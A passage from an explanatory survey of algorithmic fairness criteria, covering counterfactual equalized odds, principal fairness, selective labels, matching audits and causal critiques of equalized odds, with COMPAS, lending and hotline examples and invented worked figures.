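Mishler and colleagues also developed a way to make an existing tool at least approximately satisfy counterfactual equalized odds. Like Hardt and colleagues, they change some of its yes-or-no predictions at random, with a separate probability for each combination of group and original prediction. They choose the four probabilities that minimize errors against Y^0 while keeping the gaps between groups in both error rates within set limits. They estimate the error rates with the doubly robust estimator. After the probabilities are calculated, adjusting a prediction requires only the person's group and the original prediction, so the method works even if the tool's maker keeps its formula secret.

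A test of the method used 5,278 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and limited each gap in error rates to 5 percentage points. Detention is the intervention, so Y^0 is whether a defendant would reoffend if released.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, original | 43% | 24% |
| False positive rate, adjusted | 39% | 42% |
| False negative rate, original | 30% | 53% |
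| False negative rate, adjusted | 36% | 41% |

The adjustment turns 9% of Black defendants' high scores into low ones and 23% of white defendants' low scores into high ones. The overall error rate rises from 36% to 39%. Most of the gap in false positives closes because the tool now flags more white defendants who would not reoffend. Critics argue that such criteria can leave everyone worse off.

The original rates are close to the ones ProPublica calculated from recorded arrests, so if these estimates are right, replacing Y with Y^0 hardly changes the COMPAS dispute. But the estimates are rough. The data do not record who was released before trial, so Mishler and colleagues counted anyone who left jail within three days. Apart from race and the COMPAS score, they could adjust only for gender, age, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge. They present the exercise as an illustration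 and decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS.

The assumptions are more plausible for the Allegheny hotline, where the records contain most of what the workers saw. Mishler and colleagues still had to exclude about 20% of calls because an investigation was almost certain. They trained a tool on the rest and limited each gap to 1 point. The adjusted tool flagged almost nobody when they counted false positives as more than one and a half times as bad as false negatives, and everyone when they counted false negatives as more than twice as bad as false positives. Both versions satisfy counterfactual equalized odds but are useless. Mishler and colleagues suggest building the constraint into the training of a new tool where possible.

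### Principal fairness

Counterfactual equalized odds groups people only by what would happen without the intervention. Two students who would both fail without a tutor count as alike, even if a tutor would help only one of them. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) groups people by both potential outcomes, with and without the intervention. A decision satisfies principal fairness if it is independent of A within each group.

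Their example is a judge who decides whether to detain people before trial:

| | Group 1 detained | Group 0 detained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: no new crime either way | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Preventable: new crime only if released | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Dangerous: new crime either way | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Backlash: new crime only if detained | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

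The judge satisfies principal fairness because the two groups' percentages match in every row. But among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group 1 (66%) and 160 of 260 in group 0 (62%), which violates counterfactual equalized odds. The rates differ because these totals combine preventable and dangerous people, and dangerous people make up a larger share of group 1's total. If nobody could commit a crime while detained, the dangerous and backlash rows would be empty and the two criteria would be the same.

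The right criterion depends on the purpose of the decision. Hotline workers have to investigate whenever a child seems to be in danger, even if the investigation is unlikely to succeed, so the relevant outcome is Y^0. A school with few tutors has more reason to ask who would benefit, which requires Y^1 as well as Y^0.

Principal fairness is harder to check, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Imai and Jiang show that the detention rates for each type can be calculated if there is no unmeasured confounding and detention never causes a crime. The second assumption rules out the backlash type that their example includes.

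Neither principal fairness nor counterfactual equalized odds implies counterfactual fairness. Imai and Jiang describe a trait X that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 overall but is more often high in group 1. A judge detains people in group 1 if X is at least 0.8 and people in group 0 if it is at least 0.4. How detention would affect people is unrelated to X or group. The rule detains 36% of each group whatever their potential outcomes, so it satisfies both criteria. Yet the 40% of people with X between 0.4 and 0.8 would get a different decision if their group were different.

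Principal fairness applies both to a score and to the decisions people make after seeing it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which reports early results of a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, the judge saw a pretrial risk score only if the case number ended in an even digit. The score had little overall effect on bail decisions. It seemed to widen an existing difference between men and women but had little effect on racial differences.

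In the same trial, 31 of the 219 people whose bail was set above $1,000 were involved in new criminal activity, which Imai and Jiang take as evidence that detention does not always prevent crime. The evidence is weak because some of those people may have paid the bail and gone home. The trial also randomized only the score, and the judge still chose the bail, partly using information the researchers did not have. The researchers therefore tested how sensitive their results were to unmeasured confounding.

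### Outcomes seen only after some decisions

The hotline records later referrals for every family, but in lending, nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that an audit limited to approved applicants always finds equal true positive rates, because the lender approved everyone in it. Such an audit therefore cannot detect a gap between groups. The lender could also predict whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions distort the measured gap. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, 450 of whom would repay, and the lender approves 270 of those 450. The true positive rate is 60% in both groups. If the predictions wrongly count 50 rejected applicants in one group as repayers, that group's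 measured rate falls to 270 of 500, or 54%, and the audit finds a gap that does not exist.

Valdrighi and colleagues limit this error by reweighting the applicants the lender approved under any past policy so that they resemble those it now rejects. In partly simulated tests, their method came close to the fairness and performance of a lender that knew every outcome. But like Mishler and colleagues, they assume that approval depends only on recorded features.

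If that assumption is doubtful, an analyst can calculate a range instead of a single figure. In an invented example, a court releases 600 defendants and detains 400. Of those released, 480 are not arrested again, and a tool had flagged 96 of those 480, a false positive rate of 20%. The tool also flagged 300 of the 400 detained. If those 300 would all have been arrested again after release and the other 100 would not, the tool's false positive rate among all 1,000 defendants is 17%. If only the other 100 would have been arrested again, the rate is 51%.

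*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much people with missing outcomes differ from similar people whose outcomes we know. The paper applies this method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, where an analysis that ignored unrecorded factors suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. It then calculates how strong the unrecorded factors would have to be for the gap to disappear, so readers can judge whether factors that strong are plausible.

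Another approach compares decision-makers who differ in leniency but handle similar cases. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City. Suppose judges who release 60%, 75% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 14%, 17% and 20% among those they release. Extending this trend suggests that about 22% would commit misconduct if every defendant were released. This approach does not require a record of everything the judges knew, but the estimate depends on how the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges.

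Arnold and colleagues compare the average risk scores of Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct if released, a version of separation measured against Y^0. A conventional algorithm's scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Dobbie, Arnold and Hull, 2021) had already found this kind of discrimination in algorithms whose training data did not include race. To remove the gap, Arnold and colleagues adjust each input, such as prior convictions, by the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new algorithm had no gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, so it does not show that the gap can be closed without losing accuracy. The adjustment also uses race explicitly, which Arnold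 and colleagues warn could be legally risky.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a regulator could show that a better algorithm exists when some outcomes are missing. If the regulator measures fairness by demographic parity, which does not depend on outcomes, they can sometimes construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. For other measures of fairness, they assume that recorded characteristics explain why some outcomes are missing.

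### When Y^0 is itself unjust or badly recorded

Y^0 removes the effect of the decision in question but keeps the effects of everything that happened to a person earlier, including any discrimination that made them more likely to fail or reoffend. Coston and colleagues consider this a strength, because a girl who is likely to fail needs a tutor even if the cause is her teachers' neglect. That argument works when the intervention is help but is much less convincing when it is jail, since a court could satisfy counterfactual equalized odds and still detain more members of a group because past discrimination had raised their risk.

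Imai and Jiang acknowledge that discrimination can make potential outcomes differ by race. They propose comparing people with the same family background, experiences and exposure to historical injustice, assuming that race itself does not make anyone more dangerous. Among such people, a decision that satisfies principal fairness also satisfies demographic parity, calibration and both versions of equalized odds. But they warn that if these background factors are close stand-ins for race, comparing only people who share them can allow discrimination through those factors.

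Biased recording is a more serious problem, because in practice Y^0 is whatever the authorities would have recorded without the intervention. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants each include 300 who would reoffend if released. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of those 300 and 20% of the rest. Police would catch 80% of the reoffenders in group 1 but only 40% in group 0. If we treat rearrest as Y^0, the false positive rate is 24% in group 1 and 30% in group 0, because more of group 0's correct flags are counted as false positives. Equalizing these rates would require flagging more people in group 1, which is more heavily policed, or fewer in group 0.

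The estimators described above cannot detect this because they reconstruct missing records but cannot correct biased ones. Hotline referrals have a similar weakness because they depend on who gets reported. Arnold and colleagues adjust for the possibility that biased policing inflates Black defendants' prior convictions, but their measure of misconduct includes new arrests, which the same policing could inflate. The measure also includes failure to appear in court, which depends less on the police.

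## Matching people across groups to reconcile equalized odds with predictive parity

A court faces the conflict behind the COMPAS dispute whether it measures errors against recorded arrests or against what defendants would do if released. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, and Northpointe defended its tool by pointing to predictive parity. In general, an imperfect tool can't provide both when the groups have different base rates (shares of people with the outcome).

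### Why the two criteria conflict

An invented example has two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In group 1, 600 people have prior convictions, compared with 200 in group 0. In both groups, 70% of people with prior convictions and 20% of people without them reoffend. A tool flags everyone with prior convictions. The last column shows what would happen if the tool had the same error rates in group 0 as in group 1.

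| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Group 0 with group 1's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 420 | 140 | 252 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 180 | 60 | 252 |
| False positive rate | 36% | 9% | 36% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 53% | 16% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity but has very different error rates across groups. Equalizing the error rates would make a flag much less reliable in group 0, which has fewer reoffenders to find and more people to flag by mistake.

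Chouldechova derives the conflict from an equation that holds in any group. If p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that lowering black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate, while keeping flags equally reliable, would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%.

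Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that state a probability. They require the score to be calibrated in each group and to have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome, and likewise among people without it. A score can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. In a group with base rate p, let s be the average score of people with the outcome and t the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so p = ps + (1 − p)t, or p/(1 − p) = t/(1 − s). If s and t are the same in both groups, p must be too, except when s = 1 and t = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three requirements only if prediction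 is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### Beigang's matched criteria

An auditor can't change the groups' base rates but can choose which people to compare. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) argues that equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict when auditors apply them to matched groups.

Researchers developed matching for studies in which they cannot assign a treatment at random. To study a drug, they might pair each patient who took it with a patient of the same age and health who did not. In a fairness audit, group membership takes the place of the drug, and the auditor pairs people from different groups who have similar characteristics. Exact matching requires those characteristics to be identical. Propensity score matching pairs people whose characteristics give them a similar estimated probability of belonging to a given group.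 Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use propensity score matching in *Whence Is A Model Fair?* because they are concerned that how developers sample data can distort measurements of fairness.

The matched criteria use the ordinary formulas but apply them only to the matched sample, M:

- Matched equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y, M) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y, M), for y = 0 and y = 1
- Matched predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = 1, M) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = 1, M)

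Matching removes the conflict only if it makes the base rates equal. It does this if the matching variables account for the whole difference in outcomes between the groups, so that Y is independent of A among people who share them. In the invented example, matching on prior convictions is enough. The auditor pairs the 200 people with convictions in group 0 with 200 of the 600 in group 1, and the 400 people without convictions in group 1 with 400 of the 800 in group 0. If the selected people reoffend at the usual rates, 220 of the 600 people in each matched group reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 140 of the 220 who reoffend and 60 of the 380 who don't. Both groups now have a false positive rate of 16% and a false negative rate of 36%, and 70% of the people flagged in each group reoffend.

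When base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy both criteria, but it can also satisfy one and fail the other. According to Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Beigang's argument implies that an unfair system would fail both criteria to the same extent once the groups are perfectly matched. That does not follow from equal base rates alone. Suppose half of each matched group reoffends. In one group, the tool's false positive and false negative rates are both 20%. In the other, the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 60%. In both groups, 80% of flagged people reoffend, so the tool satisfies predictive parity but fails equalized odds. Predictive value differs only among the people the tool did not flag, of whom 20% reoffend in the first group and 40% in the second.

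### Matching COMPAS defendants

Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), includes a case study that applies his fairness criteria to a popular tool for predicting recidivism. Honenberger and colleagues used ProPublica's COMPAS data in a separate test of matching. They matched black and white defendants on sex, age and number of prior convictions, and restricted some comparisons to a single type of charge. The table gives the differences between the two groups in percentage points.

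| Records compared | False positive gap | False negative gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charges, unmatched (8,732) | 22 | 20 | 5 |
| All charges, matched exactly, including on charge (2,000) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Battery, unmatched (1,366) | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Battery, matched by removing records (1,052) | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Theft, unmatched (1,105) | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Theft, matched by duplicating records (1,458) | 9 | 8 | 4 |

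Matching narrowed the error-rate gaps in each comparison but did not close them, and black defendants had the higher false positive rate in every data set. Honenberger and colleagues measure the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity by adding the two error-rate gaps and subtracting the predictive value gap. Exact matching reduced this measure from 37 points to 11. The whole reduction came from the smaller error-rate gaps, since a smaller predictive value gap raises the measure.

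The exactly matched sample has the smallest gaps but is the least representative. Exact matching reduced the share of defendants with more than one prior conviction from 51% to 20%, and some records appear up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues recommend against using this sample. The matched battery and theft samples resemble the original defendants more closely, but they were matched on broad categories. A defendant with two prior convictions counts as a match for one with twenty, so differences in criminal history may remain.

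Chouldechova reached a similar result with a regression, which adjusts for differences without discarding anyone. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a COMPAS score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining difference could come from other information COMPAS uses that is related to race. Base rates can't fully explain the difference unless they also differ among defendants with similar records.

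The philosophical debate has continued since Beigang's proposal. Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, treat the impossibility results as an unresolved problem and examine whether philosophical work on feasibility can help.

### What the matching variables decide

The conflict returns if the matching variables leave out a reason for the difference in outcomes. For example, if police catch reoffenders in group 1 more often than reoffenders with the same record in group 0, the matched groups will have different rearrest rates, and by the equation an imperfect tool again cannot satisfy both criteria. Honenberger and colleagues give socioeconomic status, which the COMPAS data do not record, as another possible cause.

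Matching on too much creates a different problem. If the auditor matches on everything the tool uses, the matched groups receive the same predictions. If those variables also account for the difference in outcomes between the groups, the tool passes both tests however badly it predicts. The tests then show only whether similar people receive similar predictions. In the invented example, even a tool that flagged only people *without* convictions would pass.

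The data also can't determine which variables to match on. In the two lending scenarios of Hardt and colleagues, X3 equals X2 plus group membership, A. If the auditor matches applicants on X3, people in each pair have the same score R* and the same chance of repaying, so R* satisfies both matched criteria. Matching on X3 is reasonable in Scenario II, where X3 is wealth. In Scenario I, the lender created X3 by adding group membership to a financial record, X2, so matching on X3 hides the profiling, while matching on X2 would expose it. Once someone has chosen the variables, the matched criteria depend only on the joint distribution, so the theorem of Kilbertus and colleagues about observational criteria also applies to them.

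People without a counterpart drop out of the audit. In the invented example, these include 400 people in group 1 with convictions. The tool flags all 400, but 120 of them will not reoffend. Those 120 make up two-thirds of group 1's false positives, and the matched audit shows no gap because it leaves them out. The auditor could instead duplicate group 0's records, but only if group 0 has at least one suitable person. The requirement that each kind of person appear in both groups is called positivity, and *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* lists it among the standard assumptions for estimating causal effects in this way.

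Matching can also hide the injustice behind a difference in base rates. If heavier policing gave people in group 1 more convictions, matching on convictions treats someone with an inflated record as similar to someone without one. Honenberger and colleagues warn that matching will then underestimate unfairness. Matching on convictions blocks the indirect path from race to the prediction, so the auditor has in effect accepted convictions as a resolving variable.

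Beigang's thesis separates predictive fairness from allocative fairness, which suggests a possible reply. One could argue that the matched criteria apply only to the prediction, and that courts and lawmakers should deal with unjust base rates when they decide what happens to the people flagged. This division of labor is reasonable if they do so. But when the tool wrongly flags a defendant because of an inflated record, the prediction may determine whether the court orders detention.

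### Comparing a person with their own counterfactual

Matching compares two real people. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, instead compare a patient with the same patient as a member of another group. Their criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, requires the same prediction for both versions if both would have the same outcome. Formally, for every pair of groups a and a′ and every outcome y:

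P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a} = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a′} = y, A = a)

A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion but can fail counterfactual fairness. Unlike matching on convictions, the criterion also lets a person's features change with their group, so an effect of race on the patient's record remains visible.

The formula differs slightly from the verbal definition. It conditions each side on that side's own outcome, so the right-hand side can include cases where the patient's actual outcome was different. The training method follows the verbal definition and penalizes different predictions only when the two outcomes are the same.

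Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on records of 129,633 hospital patients, using a neural network to generate counterfactual versions of each patient. Without the penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other group lowered the predicted probability of a long stay, on average, even when the outcome stayed the same. The penalty greatly reduced these differences. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it. For long stays, accuracy fell only from 85.1% in the ordinary model to 84.3% under the strongest penalty, but for deaths in hospital it fell from 89.3% to 80.0%.

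These results show fairness only within the causal model that the network learned. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a different causal process could produce the same records, and that a predictor might be unfair under it. Their criterion also does not test whether a flag is equally reliable in each group, so it does not reconcile equalized odds with predictive parity.

### Deciding which paths are legitimate

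*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, addresses the conflict between predictive parity and demographic parity, which the paper calls statistical parity. Its business necessity rule requires the group difference in predictions to be zero along unacceptable causal paths. Along each path that business necessity covers, that difference must equal the group difference in true outcomes. The rule leads to demographic parity if the law accepts no paths and, Plečko and Bareinboim argue, to predictive parity if it accepts them all.

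They illustrate this with a hypothetical court that accepts differences due to age and sex but rejects the direct effect of race and its indirect effect through criminal history. In the COMPAS data, they estimate that the direct effect raises non-white defendants' predicted reoffending by 6 percentage points but barely changes their actual reoffending. The indirect effect is 7.7 points for the predictions and 5.1 for actual reoffending. COMPAS therefore fails the court's test for both effects. The spurious parts are 3.8 and 3.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

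The link with predictive parity holds only if the predictor is also accurate. Suppose race affects reoffending only directly, the court accepts that path, and the base rates are 50% in the first group and 30% in the second. A tool that flags a random 50% of the first group and a random 30% of the second reproduces the 20-point difference. But 50% of those it flags in the first group reoffend, compared with 30% in the second, so it fails predictive parity.

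The conflict with equalized odds also remains. If the court accepts every path and the tool predicts as accurately as its data allow, its scores will be equally reliable in each group, but its error rates can still differ between groups, as they did in the COMPAS dispute.

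## The case that causal graphs discredit equalized odds

Baer and colleagues argue that equalized odds is the wrong criterion, not one of two kinds of fairness to be traded off against each other when it conflicts with predictive parity. They call separation, the version of equalized odds for scores, "fundamentally unhelpful" because of the order of events. Lenders, courts and colleges usually predict future outcomes, so the features they use come before the outcome and often help cause it. In a causal graph with that order, comparing people with the same outcome does not block the paths from the protected attribute A to the prediction.

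### Three features of a loan applicant

In their main example, a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay (Y). The graph has these arrows, where A is race:

- A → hair color
- A → credit rating → Y
- interest rate → Y

Suppose the lender bases its score on only one of these features. Hair color has no effect on repayment and is only a stand-in for race, so a score based on it should fail a fairness criterion, and it does fail separation. But a score based on the credit rating also fails separation. Luck affects repayment too, so some people with poor ratings repay, and among those who repay, the group with lower ratings will still have lower ratings on average. A score based on the interest rate fails as well. The rate is unrelated to race in the population, but repayment is a collider, so the two become correlated once we condition on repayment.

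Separation therefore does not help the lender distinguish hair color from the two features that affect repayment. The lender could use the interest rate under demographic parity and the credit rating under calibration, but could not use hair color under either. Unless the lender gives everyone the same score, it can satisfy separation only by using race directly to cancel out race's influence through other features.

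### Two applicants with the same rating

Baer and colleagues work out what this cancellation involves when the outcome is a number, such as the amount repaid. They assume that Y equals the credit rating X2 times a slope β, plus noise with variance σ². Within group a, ratings follow a normal distribution with mean μ_a and variance σ_a². The score that satisfies separation is

R = β[X2 − (1 − ρ_a)μ_a]/ρ_a + Z, where ρ_a = β²σ_a²/(β²σ_a² + σ²)

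Here ρ_a is the share of the variation in a group's outcomes that ratings account for, and Z is random noise that the lender adds to some groups' scores.

Suppose the slope and all the variances are 1, and the average rating is 0 in the first group and 2 in the second. The best forecast of anyone's outcome is then their rating. Some of the people whose outcome was 3 were lucky, so their average rating is below 3. It is 1.5 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, halfway between 3 and the group's average. To remove this difference, the lender must use the score R = 2·X2 − μ_a. Two applicants with a rating of 3 have the same expected outcome, but the one in the first group receives a score of 6 and the one in the second receives a 4.

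These numbers overstate the loss of accuracy. The formula makes the average score among people with a given outcome equal that outcome, which separation does not require. If the groups are the same size, the lender can replace R with 0.4 + 0.6R, which still satisfies separation. The two applicants' scores become 4 and 2.8, and the mean squared error falls from 2 to 1.2, compared with 1 for the rating itself. The applicants still receive different scores despite having the same rating.

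Separation also requires scores to be equally spread out in both groups among people with the same outcome. Without added noise, the variance of R around the outcome is σ²/ρ_a. (The paper gives the variance of the rating, for people with the same outcome, as σ²ρ_a. It should be σ²ρ_a/β², which is the same when the slope is 1, and the paper's formula for the noise is consistent with this correction.) If ratings in the second group have a variance of 4, they account for 80% of the variation in that group's outcomes, compared with 50% in the first group. The variance of the scores is then 1.25 in the second group and 2 in the first, so the lender must add noise with a variance of 0.75 to the second group's scores. In general, the lender adds noise to the scores of the group whose ratings vary more, because ratings predict that group's outcomes better. Baer and colleagues compare this to "Harrison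 Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that handicaps talented people to make everyone equal.

Hardt and colleagues could reply that the cost of degrading one group's predictions gives the lender a reason to improve the other's. But this reply depends on better information being available. If the remaining errors are due only to luck, the lender bears the cost indefinitely and cannot reduce it.

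### When the outcome comes first

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that separation works well in their other main example, a program that shows ads for programming jobs. Y is whether someone is a programmer, and separation allows the program to use visits to a programming website but not visits to Pinterest, which depend only on gender. Separation therefore identifies the suspicious feature in this example, which it failed to do for the lender.

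They consider this example unrealistic, because an advertiser does not usually know who is a programmer. It records who clicks on the ad, and a click is an imperfect sign of being a programmer. In an invented audience, 40% of men and 10% of women are programmers. Of the programmers, 80% visit the website and 50% would click on the ad. Of everyone else, 10% visit and 10% would click. Within each of these two groups, visiting and clicking are unrelated. If the advertiser targets visitors to the website, it reaches 80% of programmers of either gender. But it reaches 64% of the men who would click and only 35% of the women who would, because a larger share of those men are programmers. Using clicks in place of the real outcome is enough to make the program fail equalized odds.

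One reply is that many classifiers detect something that already exists. A chest X-ray shows the effects of pneumonia, and Makar and D'Amour argued that separation is a sensible requirement there. Diagnosis is too common to dismiss as a rare exception. But this reply does not apply to all medical predictions. Makar and D'Amour also give the example of predicting cardiovascular disease from environmental risk factors, which come before the disease, and there the relationship between fairness and robustness is different. The problem with clicks can also arise in diagnosis if Y is a doctor's fallible note instead of the disease itself.

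### Parity by signal

Hardt and colleagues favored equalized odds partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Baer and colleagues object that nobody can build a perfect predictor when luck affects the outcome. The best achievable prediction is the expected outcome given A and all the features, which they call the signal, θ. In the loan example, the signal is the credit rating times the slope, and a lender who used it as the score would violate separation.

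They propose a different criterion, parity by signal, which requires R to be independent of A given θ. People with the same expected outcome must have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. The two applicants with a rating of 3 have the same signal, so giving them scores of 6 and 4 violates parity by signal, but giving both a score of 3 satisfies it.

In practice nobody knows the signal, so Baer and colleagues suggest comparing R with another prediction that we have reason to think is more accurate. They also describe a case that their criterion does not handle. A college wants to predict which applicants will drop out, using their SAT scores but not their socioeconomic status, although both affect the outcome. Because the signal combines the two, parity by signal does not let the college make full use of SAT scores while excluding socioeconomic status. For this case they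 recommend the causal requirement that race have no effect on the prediction except through the SAT score.

Another problem is that the signal can include group membership. In Scenario I of Hardt and colleagues, the most accurate score adds A to an applicant's financial record. That score looked like profiling, but it satisfies parity by signal because it depends only on the signal. The most accurate score in Scenario II also satisfies parity by signal. The criterion therefore has the same difficulty telling the two scenarios apart as the one it is meant to replace.

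### One standard, different error rates

A related objection comes from research on discrimination by people. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) discusses tests that compare how often a lender's white and minority borrowers repay. These rates can differ even if the lender holds everyone to the same standard. The standard determines how likely applicants who only just qualify are to repay, but the overall rate also depends on how many applicants are far above it. Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates the standards themselves. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates can mislead in practice.

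*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applies this reasoning to equalized odds. If detaining any defendant has the same benefits and drawbacks, a court should detain everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. When groups have different mixes of high-risk and low-risk people, that policy produces different error rates across the groups.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 defendants each include people with a 20%, 40% or 60% risk of reoffending. The court first detains only those with a 60% risk. It then equalizes the error rates by also detaining 40%-risk defendants in group 0.

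| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 200 | 540 |
| People with a 40% risk | 300 | 360 |
| People with a 60% risk | 500 | 100 |
| False positive rate, same threshold | 37% | 6% |
| False negative rate, same threshold | 35% | 81% |
| False positive rate, lower threshold for group 0 | 37% | 37% |
| False negative rate, lower threshold for group 0 | 35% | 35% |

The court now satisfies equalized odds, but it jails people in group 0 while releasing people in group 1 who are just as likely to reoffend. An auditor who looked only at error rates would approve of this double standard, but would object if the court applied the same standard to both groups.

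Corbett-Davies and Goel find a similar pattern when they estimate the risk of violent rearrest in the COMPAS data. If 25% is the best threshold for everyone, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to use 17% for one group and 31% for the other. They assign the lower threshold to Black defendants but also explain that white defendants would face too strict a standard, so the figures appear to be reversed.

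A rewritten version of the paper by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) uses a case where being flagged benefits high-risk people. Doctors can screen everyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%, with no limit on the number of tests. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%), and this policy screens 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. Closing that gap would mean not testing some people who should be tested or testing some who should not. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that the best policy has unequal false positive rates for almost every combination of risk distributions. The theorem concerns only exact equality, so it does not imply that the gaps are usually large.

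Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the idea that equalizing error rates rewards better data. They estimated risk slightly more accurately for Black defendants than for white ones, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then made the Black defendants' scores less informative by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal when those scores were barely better than random, with a 57% chance of ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender. This shows that a false positive rate is a poor measure of how informative the data are. The result is a weaker objection to equalized odds, which also requires equal false negative rates. With such poor scores, the tool would probably miss a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones and so still violate equalized odds.

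A group's false positive rate can also fall without the group being better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin charging Black people with minor drug offenses. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not reoffend. The new policy then adds 500 low-risk defendants who also would not reoffend, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the court still detains the same 100 people, and prosecutors have charged 500 more.

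The argument for a single threshold assumes that the risk estimates are good. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from zip codes alone, ignores income and credit history, and applies one threshold to everyone. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still refuses creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. Comparing error rates would reveal a large gap between Black and white applicants who would repay. That gap would be a reason to ask why the bank ignores income, though it would not prove discrimination.

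### Equal errors in an unequal world

The critics so far object that equalized odds pulls decisions away from the most accurate predictions. In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) make nearly the opposite complaint, that "equal error rates reproduce existing biases". They define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect effect that includes a bias. They call a prediction unfair if it contains a disparity.

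In one of Traag and Waltman's examples, racial bias affects who has a job, and having a job affects income. A tool that predicts employment from income satisfies separation, because income depends on race only through employment. They still consider the prediction unfair, because it passes on the bias in hiring. Suppose 80% of white people and 60% of Black people have jobs, and in each group the tool misclassifies 10% of people with jobs and 10% of people without them. It predicts that 74% of white people and 58% of Black people are employed, so most of the 20-point gap remains. To close the gap, the tool would need different error rates for the two groups.

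Whether a predictor of employment should close the racial gap in its predictions depends on how people use them. If a landlord uses them to choose tenants, bias in hiring also puts Black people at a disadvantage in finding housing. If an agency uses them to find unemployed people who need help, raising the predicted employment rate of Black people would cause it to miss some of those in need.

In Traag and Waltman's other example, race and religiosity both affect church attendance, and a tool predicts religiosity from attendance. Equally religious people of different races attend church at different rates, so the tool's error rates differ by race and it fails separation. They still consider the prediction fair because none of the effects is unjustified. This is convincing as long as no decision depends on the prediction. If a religious school used it to select pupils, religious children from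 the group that attends less often would have grounds for complaint.

### People, coins and rooms

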